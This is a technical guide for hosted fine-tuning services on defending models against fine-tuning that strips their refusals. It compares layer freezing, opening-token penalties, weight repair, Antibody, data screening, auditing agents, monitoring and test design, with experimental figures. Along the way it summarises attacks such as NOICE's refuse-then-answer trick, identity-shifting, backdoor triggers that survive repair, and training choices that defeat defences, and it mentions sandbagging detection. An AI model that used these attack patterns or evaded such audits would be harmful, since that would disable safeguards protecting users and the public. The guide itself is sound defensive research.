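Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ has a 0 for every frozen weight and a 1 for every other, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. With the user gradient $(2, -1)$ from before and the mask $(1, 0)$, only the first weight changes. The mask does not depend on the data, so the provider needs no safety examples once it has chosen the layers.

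Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing some of a model's layers during fine-tuning. To choose the layers, they first trained a model on harmful examples until it stopped refusing. They then ran the original model alongside the trained one and copied the original's activations into the trained model, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, copying at the early layers had no effect, but copying from about layer 15 onward restored the refusals. They froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary instructions.

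| Harmful share of the data | Refusal rate, nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | 18 layers frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The ranges cover three training runs, and the original model refused 92–96% of the harmful test prompts. At 5%, freezing preserved most refusals and the model still learned the ordinary task, but the benefit was mostly gone at 15%. The position of the frozen layers mattered, since freezing the same number elsewhere did almost nothing (last column).

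When all 100 examples were harmful, six models from four families had refusal rates of at most 3% despite the freezing. The training had removed refusals in a different way, since after the freeze on Llama, the original model's activations restored refusals at layer 27 or 28 instead of layer 15. The refusal rate somewhat overstates the failure, because some answers without a standard refusal phrase still gave no harmful help. The share of such answers rose from 7% to 30% across the six models, but on Llama, Llama-Guard still rated 89–92% of the answers unsafe.

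Li and colleagues earlier proposed SPPFT, a method that freezes a band of middle layers, and tested it on ordinary instructions and on data containing hidden triggers. When Lee and colleagues tried the bands Li's team had published against direct harmful training on four models, refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. The right layers to freeze also differ between models. With only the last layer left trainable, OLMo-2-13B kept a refusal rate of 90–96% after 100 harmful examples, while Llama's fell to 3% or less. A provider therefore has to find and test the right layers separately for every base model it offers.

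Freezing is still worth considering for accidental contamination because it adds no computation to the job. Lee and colleagues recommend it when a few per cent of a customer's data happen to be harmful, but not when the customer can choose that percentage.

### Penalising drift in the first words of a response

A refusal usually begins with a few predictable words, such as "I cannot" or "Sorry", and those words strongly influence what follows. Huang and colleagues describe a method called constrained SFT that makes it costly for training to change the start of a response. The general form is

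$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \sum_{t} \lambda_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the response before word $t$ (strictly, before token $t$), and $\theta_0$ is again a frozen copy of the original model. The weight $\lambda_t$ is large for the first few words and small or zero afterwards. The user's examples can therefore still change the body of an answer while the opening stays close to what the original would have written.

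There is good reason to expect this penalty to help, because the identity-shifting attack and Guo and colleagues' apology test both worked through the opening words. The provider has to run each batch through the frozen copy, but it can apply the penalty to the customer's own examples, so it doesn't need a separate safety dataset.

The penalty is weak against attacks that leave a response's opening words unchanged. Huang and colleagues describe one called NOICE, which trains a model on harmless questions to refuse first, announce that the safety inspection is over and then answer. Even if the penalty kept the opening words exactly the same, the model might still refuse a harmful request as before and then answer it.

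### Repairing the weights after training

Post-tuning methods let the training run normally and then edit the result. Safe LoRA is a well-known example that projects the user's update onto directions related to safety. Lee and colleagues tested a close variant on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapted, they first calculated what the developer's later training, including the safety training, had changed:

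$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\mathsf T}}{\sigma_1(V)^2}.$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ comes from the model before that training, $W_{\text{aligned}}$ from the released model, and $\sigma_1(V)$ is the largest singular value of $V$, a measure of its size. Multiplying the user's update $D$ by $C$ keeps the parts of $D$ along the strongest directions of $V$ and shrinks the rest. The method replaces $D$ with $CD$ only if the cosine similarity between $D$ and $CD$ is below a threshold $\tau$.

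Suppose the earlier training changed only the first of two coordinates and the user's update is $(3, 4)$. The projected update is $(3, 0)$, and its cosine similarity to the user's update is 0.6. The method replaces the update with its projection if $\tau = 0.7$ but leaves it alone if $\tau = 0.5$.

Lee and colleagues applied this to two versions of an ordinary attack with 100 harmful examples. Both versions had reduced refusals to zero. With $\tau = 1$, which projects essentially every update, the refusal rate recovered to 88–96% for one version and 80–94% for the other. With $\tau = 0.5$, it stayed at 4% or below.

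The successful setting left only 8–17% of the update's original size. Shrinking each update by the same amount without changing its direction brought refusals back to 48–78% and 28–70%. The directions therefore matter, but much of the effect comes from undoing most of the training. These runs used only harmful data, so they can't show how much of a customer's task would survive. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the approach's premise that safety occupies directions of its own.

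A second repair looks only at the user's update. Singular value decomposition splits the update into simple components ranked by size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots$$

The provider then deletes the largest few, on the theory that a short harmful training run does most of its damage there. Deleting the top two restored refusal rates to 76–100% on four models, while deleting two at random never raised them above 26%.

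However, this repair depended on the training recipe. On Llama, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after three epochs of training with LoRA on the attention matrices. It recovered 74% with LoRA on all seven types of matrix, and only 35% when that training ran for eight epochs. Neither change was intended to defeat the repair.

The repair can also remove improvements the customer paid for. In nine runs that mixed harmful and ordinary data, Lee and colleagues deleted the fewest components that would restore refusals. The model kept 98% of its improvement in predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in how closely its own answers matched them. A provider that looked only at the first figure would think the repair had removed almost none of the improvement.

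Testing harmless prompts is just as important. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added the original model's internal signal for refusal back into a damaged Qwen model's activations. The model then refused 98% of harmful prompts, close to the original's 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones, while the original had refused none.

*SLDR* (2026) tries to limit such side effects by repairing only a small set of safety-sensitive layers and applying the repair only under certain conditions. This requires control over how the model runs as well as how it trains, so it's most practical for a provider that serves the model itself.

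### What each method needs

The methods differ a good deal in what a provider must prepare in advance and what each job then costs.

| Method | What the provider must hold | Extra cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | A trusted safety dataset | Training on the added examples |
| Gradient surgery | A trusted safety dataset and, for the stronger version, a frozen copy of the original model | About 2 times the memory-time of ordinary training, or 3.8 times with the frozen copy |
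| Freezing layers | A tested list of layers for each base model | None |
| Penalty on the first words | A frozen copy of the original model | One pass through the copy for each batch |
| Projecting the update | The weights from before safety training and the released weights | Some matrix multiplication, with no extra training |
| Deleting the largest components | The original weights, or the LoRA update itself | One decomposition per adapted matrix, with no extra training |

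Of these methods, gradient surgery has the best evidence for a provider that can't tell how much harmful data a customer has submitted, though that evidence comes mainly from the method's own developers. If the provider is mainly worried about ordinary customers with slightly dirty data, mixing and freezing cost much less and may be enough. Only the provider has a closed model's weights from before safety training, while developers of open models often publish theirs as a separate "base" version.

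### Antibody: a method that splits in two

Some methods span more than one stage. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for hosted services with one part that acts before the user's training and another that acts during it. Only the first part would carry over to released weights.

In the first part, the provider trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}}).$$

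The first term teaches ordinary refusals. The second is

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi-\theta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi),$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful answers and $\phi$ ranges over models whose weights lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the current ones. The difference measures how much more likely a small change to the weights could make those answers. When it is small, the model sits on a flat part of the harmful loss, and harmful examples produce only weak gradients at the start of fine-tuning. For the third term, the provider simulates one step of harmful training, which gives the weights $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, and trains the model to keep refusing even there.

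In the second part, the provider gives each user example a weight. For a prompt $x_i$ with the user's answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$:

$$q_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(q_j/T)}.$$

The sum runs over the examples in the batch, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A model that still refuses harmful requests should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low score. If $T = 1$ and a batch holds one ordinary example with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −2, their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the model learns almost entirely from the ordinary one. The provider recalculates the weights for every batch as the model changes.

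The two parts depend on each other, since the weights can only pick out harmful examples while the model still tends to refuse them. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each part contributes on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 20% replaced by harmful examples. Their harmful score comes from the BeaverTails moderation model, so it isn't comparable with the scores for gradient surgery.

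| Version | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and fine-tuning | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| With the flatness term | 13.02% | 16.00% |
| With the flatness term and reweighting | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| Full method, which adds the refusal term | 1.24% | 15.07% |

A provider that runs both parts can cite the 1.24% figure. Someone who publishes the weights can't, because the user's script won't include the reweighting. The closest figure for them is 13.02%, but that version also omits the refusal term, which belongs to the first part. The comparison doesn't include the version they need, which has the whole first part and no reweighting.

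Even 13.02% would be too optimistic for released weights, because a user who has the weights can choose a higher learning rate. The provider in this experiment used 0.00001, and the full method's harmful score began to rise steeply at 0.0001. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) make the same division when they classify defences for open weights. They count Antibody's first part but exclude the reweighting, because it needs provider control. They didn't test Antibody, so how well the first part works on its own is still unknown.

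Antibody looks strong but uneven within a hosted service. Its harmful score on Llama-2-7B averaged 7.0% over four tasks, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training. On one of those tasks, general instruction-following, its score was 24.2%, worse than the 11.4% for the older method Lisa. Nguyen and colleagues found that the datasets used in earlier work overlapped between safety training, attack and evaluation, and built three separate sets.

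The provider runs the first part only once per model. It took 5.81 hours on one A100 GPU, against 1.00 hour for ordinary safety training. The reweighting applies to every job and raised the time for each from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. Nguyen and colleagues call this increase marginal, which is fair for a single job, but a busy service would need over 70% more training time.

### Why these methods don't bind someone with the weights

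A person who downloads a model can leave out any of the hosted-only methods, just as they can skip the ten-example repair. Gradient surgery, for example, is a short step in the code between computing the gradient and updating the weights, and removing it leaves ordinary fine-tuning. A low harmful score for one of these methods in a hosted test is therefore no evidence about what happens after the weights are released.

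A developer might instead repair a model and publish the repaired weights, but users can train those weights again. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studied repairs for LoRA adapters with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Several repairs edit the adapter's weights and reduce the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. After one epoch of training on five examples, most of the repaired backdoors worked at least 91.7% of the time. The most resistant single-round repair held the rate to 48.7%, but by the second epoch all of them had failed completely. These figures may not carry over to lost refusals, but they show how little retraining can undo an edit that looked successful.

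These methods can still help careful users, such as the hospital adapting an open model, and these users already have most of what they need. The downloaded model can serve as the frozen copy, and public datasets such as BeaverTails supply safety examples. Freezing requires nothing extra, and it worked best when the data contained a few unnoticed bad examples, which is the situation such a user is likely to face.

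This is a good reason for a developer to publish a training script, a tested list of layers to freeze, and a small safety dataset alongside its weights. The developer can then say that the method helps users who run the script to keep the model's refusals, but not that the released model resists harmful fine-tuning, because a hostile user will run a different script.

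## Step 3: add checks before, after and around the training run

The methods in Step 2 limit the damage that a training run does to a model's refusals, but they don't help a provider find out which customers mean harm. To find out, the provider has to check the fine-tuning jobs. It can screen the uploaded data, test the tuned model before serving it, monitor its use, and withdraw it if people misuse it. Nobody can impose these checks on a person who has the weights.

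### Screening the uploaded data

Providers usually screen the training file with a content classifier. Microsoft rates any harmful content by type and severity, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. The customer gets a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and pays nothing for the failed job. This is fair to honest customers, but it lets a hostile one keep trying for free, so a provider should count each account's rejected jobs.

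Such a screen should catch openly harmful examples like those in the 2023 study, but it does little against data that look harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on eight datasets designed to make a model misbehave. The tool flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, including a harmless passage about the fear of death. A provider that rejected every file with more than a few flagged examples would therefore have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the adversarial datasets.

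Another approach is to score each example by its effect on the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on 100 benign examples, selected for their effect, raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. A content filter can't catch such examples because they contain nothing harmful. *DataShield* (2026) proposes a screen that uses pairs of responses, one that complies with a request and one that refuses, to find the direction inside the model that separates them. It then scores each training example by how far the example shifts the model's internal state towards compliance.

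In the DataShield experiments, models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples ended up safer than they were before training. A provider could therefore drop a customer's highest-scoring examples and train on the rest, which would work well for careless customers. But the experiments used benign datasets, so they don't show how well the screen would work against a customer who was trying to get past it.

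*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that checks that score each training example or each conversation on its own are not enough to prevent fine-tuning attacks, however good the scoring is. A provider also needs at least one check that covers the job as a whole.

### Testing the tuned model before serving it

After training, the provider can test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a test in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and instructions for self-harm. If too many responses in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

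A test like this can reject honest customers for reasons unrelated to their data. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini passed the test, but a second model trained on the same dataset with the same settings failed. The data only taught the model to plan data analyses. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

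More seriously, a fixed set of questions misses behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. For example, a backdoored model can pass if the provider's benchmark doesn't include the trigger. To find such behaviour, the provider has to work out from the training data how the attacker intends to use the model, then test it that way.

### The auditing-agent study

Egler and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with no extra training, with access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model. The agent chose what to examine, usually over about 20 turns, and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10 with its reasons. The provider sets a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as adversarial.

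The test set had eight adversarial and five benign models, all GPT models that the team had tuned through OpenAI's service. The eight attacks came from earlier research, including identity-shifting, NOICE and a backdoor, and had all got past the existing checks. The team trained the benign models on Alpaca, HelpSteer, a dataset about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code written for teaching. It ran 20 separate audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 160 adversarial and 100 benign audits per set.

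The agent could use up to six tools. It could read individual training examples, put the same question to both models, and run a standard benchmark of the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study. An adapted version of the benchmark let it change the system prompt and rewrite the requests to match patterns in the training data. A summary tool had a cheaper model read the whole dataset in chunks, so that a few bad examples in a large file wouldn't go unread. The last tool ran Python code.

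| Tools available to the agent | Adversarial audits caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
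| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four tools and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark caught fewer than one in five attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and questions alone caught almost none. Reading the data was the agent's most useful single tool because it gave the agent something specific to test. For example, when an attack used coded text, the agent learned the code from a few training examples and then used it to question the tuned model. The summary tool was decisive when only 1% of a dataset was adversarial.

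In the headline result, the agent caught 56.2% of adversarial audits at a 1% false positive rate, which is one of the 100 benign audits. The scores are whole numbers, so moving the threshold by one point can change the results a great deal. At a threshold of 9, the agent, with its full set of tools, flagged 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and one benign audit. At a threshold of 10, it would have flagged no benign audits but only 10 adversarial ones.

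This also explains the odd result in the second-last row. Without Python, the agent caught only 4.2% of attacks at 1% false positives, but at 5% it caught almost as many as it did with the full set. The gap at 1% probably reflects a few benign scores more than any great benefit from Python. A provider choosing tools from this table would do better to start with the data, questions and adapted benchmark, which caught between 45% and 58% of attacks at all three rates.

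One false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with an actual false positive rate from nearly zero to about 5%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models, and real customers' data vary far more than that. Before relying on such an agent, a provider should test it on several hundred of its own past jobs that it has good reason to think harmless.

Repeating the audit seems to help. In a second design, ten agents audited the same job separately, and a lead agent read their reports and investigated further. With only the data and questions, this design caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent using the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1, while the team's fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so ten audits and a lead agent would add perhaps a tenth to the price of a typical job. For a tiny job like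 the ten-example attack, even one audit would cost more than the training, so a provider might need a minimum charge.

The choice of agent also mattered. Given the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but couldn't draw out the harmful behaviour. Egler and colleagues avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material, so a provider may need an auditor with some restrictions lifted. All these models are now old, and a current one would probably catch more, but attackers will adapt too. The team tried to distract its own agent and failed, but thought a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

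### Audits that use the weights

Egler and colleagues' agent could only question the models, but a provider also has their weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the weights to make a tuned model describe what its training had taught it. They tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made it report its habit. The adapter also works on models with habits that were not included in its training.

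The system was tested on nine models that attackers might have produced through a fine-tuning service. The models behaved normally on plain requests but answered harmful ones in code. In each trial, the system made five guesses at what the model had learned, and the trial succeeded if any guess was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the system identified seven of the nine models at least once.

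This figure isn't comparable to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, though the two are close, because Shenoy and colleagues' figure has no accompanying false positive rate. In a separate test for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, the adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from models that did it and in 15.8% of responses from models that didn't. A provider could use such reports as leads for an auditing agent, but they are too unreliable to justify blocking a job by themselves. The provider would also need to train a new adapter for every base model it offers.

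### Why harmless jobs are hard to clear

Egler and colleagues' agent often gave benign jobs high scores, sometimes with good reason. The model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. The insecure code was meant for teaching, but someone could use the tuned model to obtain working exploits. The protein dataset scored high because the agent took it for false medical information, which seems to have been a mistake.

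More capable tools can make this problem worse. An agent that is good at getting harmful answers from a tampered model can sometimes get them from an untampered one too. Giving the original model the same prompt helps, because if both models answer, the training probably isn't the cause.

Part of the difficulty is that the study labels jobs by the customer's intent, while much of what the agent finds is damage to the model. A customer who trains on Alpaca is innocent, but the provider still shouldn't serve a model that has lost many of its refusals. If nothing suggests bad intent, it makes sense for the provider to repair the model with a method from Step 2 and test it again, and to keep rejections and suspensions for jobs with signs of bad intent, such as a hidden trigger.

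### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

Very few fine-tuning jobs are likely to be attacks, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are adversarial, $t$ the share of those that the audit catches, and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of flagged jobs that really are adversarial is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

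With $t = 0.562$ and $f = 0.01$, the results for 10,000 jobs are as follows.

| | 10 adversarial jobs | 100 adversarial jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial jobs caught | About 6 | About 56 |
| Adversarial jobs missed | About 4 | About 44 |
| Harmless jobs flagged | About 100 | About 99 |
| Share of flagged jobs that are adversarial | 5% | 36% |

About 175 of the 10,000 jobs would have to be adversarial for half the flags to be correct. If the true false positive rate were 5%, the audit would flag about 500 harmless jobs, and if only 10 jobs were adversarial, about 1% of the flags would be correct.

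Automatic rejection on this evidence would be hard to defend, since in the first case about 19 of every 20 rejected customers would be innocent. The audit is much more useful for choosing which jobs a person should review. At an hour each, one person could review about 106 flagged jobs in less than three weeks, starting from the agent's written evidence. But the work grows with the number of jobs, and every 100,000 harmless ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI has reported that customers trained hundreds of thousands of models after its self-serve fine-tuning service opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

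The missed jobs matter more if attackers can try again. If each attack had an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, someone who submitted three would have an 82% chance ($1 - 0.562^3$) of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, since the agent was much better at catching some attacks than others, but an attacker can also learn which kind works. The provider's best response is to stop accepting jobs from a customer after the first confirmed attack.

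### Monitoring use and withdrawing the model

Before deployment, testers have to guess how an attacker will prompt the model. After deployment, the attacker has to send prompts to the provider's servers, so monitoring those prompts can reveal a trigger that the testers missed.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* page describes how the company responds to suspicious requests to GPT-5, and the same system could cover tuned models. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning and loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. That delay is reasonable for a business with one troublesome user, but it's too long for a tuned model that has lost its refusals. A provider could set a much shorter limit for models whose audit scores were high but below the threshold.

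OpenAI also asks businesses to include an anonymous user identifier with each request, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off a customer like the school chatbot team. The identifiers are optional, though, and a blocked person can return under a new account unless the business prevents it.

Withdrawal can mean removing one tuned model, suspending the customer, or closing the service, as OpenAI is doing. To withdraw the right models quickly, a provider needs records that connect each customer to their datasets, training jobs, tuned models and requests. If it finds a new kind of attack in one customer's data, it can use these records to search for the same pattern in other customers' data.

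### Whether the two settings carry similar risk

In its January 2024 brief, Stanford HAI argued that closed models with a fine-tuning API are "much closer" to open models in risk, and elsewhere it referred to "the same risks". If this were right, the checks above would make little difference.

The brief's evidence is that removing refusals cost as little for GPT-3.5 Turbo as for Llama-2. On that point the claim has held up fairly well, since all eight of Egler and colleagues' attacks got past the existing checks nearly two years later. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, similarly concludes that a policy of restricting the release of weights leaves the same weakness in every closed model that customers can fine-tune. European rules are unlikely to fill the gap, because they place a provider's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the change is significant, and removing refusals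 takes very little computing power.

However, besides the cost of removing refusals, the risk depends on how many people can use the resulting model, for how long, and whether anyone can find out. Peter Henderson, the brief's lead author, also co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which appeared a month later and gives these differences more weight. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, but they list weaker monitoring and the inability to take back access among the distinctive properties of open models.

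A host that keeps logs can trace a harmful answer to the customer and the training job behind it. Identity checks make a ban harder to escape because the attacker needs a new identity for each attempt, although it's unclear how many attackers this would deter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model but can leave in place those the platform applies from outside. These outside controls depend on a host that wants to enforce them.

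A host that has kept its customers' datasets and tuned models can also recheck them all when better auditors become available, and withdraw any model that fails. A developer that releases weights cannot do this, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges.

Open weights also let one person's work spread. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can download one of these. An attacker who tunes a closed model can share access to it, but all users lose that access if the host withdraws the model.

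How much these powers reduce the risk depends on the harm. Someone running a scam needs the model to write messages week after week, so monitoring and withdrawal can stop most of the damage. Someone who needs a single set of dangerous instructions may have them before anyone reviews the logs. To prevent that, the provider has to catch the job before serving the model or block the answer as it is produced. With an audit that misses 44% of attacks, the brief's comparison is more accurate for this kind of harm than for the scam.

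If a closed model can give dangerous help that no open model can, one successful attack on it may do more harm than the release of another open model of ordinary ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that major open-weight releases have narrowed the gap with leading closed models. As the gap narrows, attackers can get more of the help that a host's checks are meant to block from open models instead.

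Stanford HAI acknowledged that closed models might become easier to protect in future, with some loss of privacy. Egler and colleagues' study makes that loss clearer, because its most useful tool was reading the customer's training data. A hospital may be unable to let a provider, or the provider's auditing agent, read its patients' records. It might choose open weights for privacy, but it would then have to do its own screening, testing and monitoring.

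## Step 4: test a method meant for a hosted service

A provider that has picked methods from Steps 2 and 3 still has to find out how well they work on its own service. A fair test keeps the provider's side exactly as customers would encounter it and gives a simulated user every control the interface offers and no others.

### Setting up the runs

Using the control inventory from Step 1, the tester fixes everything the provider controls, including the base model, the optimizer, the system prompt and the defence itself, and lets the simulated user vary the rest. If a service accepts a data file and a number of epochs, for example, the simulated user can change only those two.

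Testing at a fixed learning rate is fair if the provider fixes it too. Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 in their experiments because the model learned its task without becoming much more harmful, and they think a commercial provider would prefer that rate for the same reasons. Their reasoning doesn't apply if customers can choose the rate.

The tester then runs three kinds of user separately, because a method can work for one and fail for another.

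| Simulated user | Training data | Settings | What the run should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Clean task data | The defaults | Whether the method spoils an ordinary job |
| Careless | Task data with a few per cent of harmful examples left in by accident | Whatever gives the best task performance | Whether refusals survive an accident |
| Hostile | Anything, chosen to defeat the method | The most damaging combination the interface allows | How often the service ends up serving a harmful model |

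Published tests often leave out at least one of these users. The survey by Huang and colleagues classifies 11 of 31 defences as tested only on harmful data and 10 as tested only on benign data.

Li and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know how the defence works, a rule they take from cryptography. The hostile user should therefore know the method, but not secrets such as the provider's private safety examples. The number of jobs should match what one customer could run before the provider suspended the account. (Attackers with no such limit, who can wear down most defences by training for longer, as Zloczower and colleagues found, are a matter for Step 6.)

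Every defended run also needs an undefended run with the same data, settings and random seed, because baselines can differ widely between experiments that look similar. In three experiments by Li and colleagues, the user could hide a trigger phrase in the training data for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Without any defence, the trigger worked on 56% of harmful requests in one experiment, 8% in another and 4% in the third. In the third experiment, the rate rose from 4% to 6% after the repair, but comparing that 6% with the 56% baseline would make the repair look very effective.

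With the twin in hand, the tester can calculate how much of the damage the method prevented:

$$\text{share prevented} = \frac{R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's refusal rate on harmful requests, and the other two terms are its refusal rates after training with and without the method. If the original model refused 90% of them, the undefended one 10% and the defended one 50%, the method prevented half the damage.

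### Four things to measure

The first thing to measure is safety, using a harm score from a named judge. Huang and colleagues point out that the harmful examples used to build the defence, simulate the attack and score the result should all be different. Otherwise, the defence may have been built with the same examples used to test it.

A test of task performance should cover more than one task, because an easy task may not reveal a loss. When Yi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.0% to 56.2%.

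A wrong refusal occurs when the tuned model turns down a harmless request. The usual measures, harmful score and task accuracy, can miss wrong refusals completely. A model that has learned to refuse every question about medicines would have a low harmful score and could still sort film reviews correctly. The tester should put the same harmless requests to the original, undefended and defended models, and include some that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

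The cost per job includes computing, staff time for reviews, and rejected jobs from honest users. The computing cost alone can be high enough to rule a method out. Yi and colleagues tested Lisa, which alternates between user data and safety data, with 20% harmful data. Lisa used 2.5 times the GPU memory-time of an ordinary job, and the fine-tuned model still had a harmful score of 43.3%.

### Two opposite errors

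Giving the simulated user too much power can make a good hosted method look useless. In BackdoorAlign, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, the provider adds a few safety examples that begin with a secret string of random tokens. It later puts the same string in front of every customer's prompt to trigger refusals. A tester who leaves out the string turns the method off. The service would never run the model that way, so the result doesn't show how well the service protects anyone.

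Li and colleagues also tested BackdoorAlign against an attacker who could edit the model's weights directly. They present this as a test of whether the method carries over to a different kind of attack, which is a reasonable question. But customers of a hosted service can't edit weights, so the results shouldn't count for or against BackdoorAlign as a defense for hosted services.

The opposite error is to fix a setting that real users can change, which makes the method look safer than it is. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports a test on Tinker in which the user could set the learning rate, the LoRA rank and the number of training steps. With fewer than five steps, the attack failed on both Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. With ten steps, GPT-OSS-120B answered 98% to 100% of the harmful test requests at least once in ten attempts, depending on the training data. A tester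 who fixed the number of steps at three would have seen the attack fail, even though any customer could have chosen ten.

The number of epochs can mislead in the same way. Yi and colleagues tracked the harmful score during training with 25% harmful data, and it kept rising under plain mixing, so the score they report at ten epochs partly reflects where they stopped. The test has to include the highest number of epochs that customers can choose.

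If a method fails at one end of a range of training settings, the provider can narrow the range instead of replacing the method. Google did something like this for Gemini. Researchers had shown that a customer who could set a tiny learning rate and read the training loss could use that information to attack the original model. According to Li and colleagues, Google responded by setting minimum values for the learning rate and batch size, which also restricted honest developers who needed finer control.

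### Testing the layers in order

A hosted service may screen the data, change the training run and test the finished model. The provider should send complete jobs through all three layers, as customers will. It should also record where each job stops, so that it knows which layer to improve.

A hostile job succeeds only if every layer fails. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ stand for the failures of the three layers in order, the chance of success is

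$$P(F_1)\times P(F_2 \mid F_1)\times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The provider may multiply the failure rates only if it measured each one on the jobs that got past the earlier layers.

Suppose a provider tests 1,000 hostile jobs. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Layer | Jobs that reach it | Jobs that get past it | Failure rate on the jobs that reach it | Failure rate when tested alone on all 1,000 jobs |
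|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screen | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| Training-stage method | 300 | 120 | 40% | 15% |
| Test before serving | 120 | 60 | 50% | 10% |

The service serves 60 harmful models, a failure rate of 6%. Multiplying the rates in the last column gives 0.45%, or between four and five models, which is too low by a factor of 13. The screen stops the crude jobs and lets through the well-disguised ones, which the later layers also miss more often. The later layers did well on all 1,000 jobs mostly because they caught crude jobs that the screen would have already stopped.

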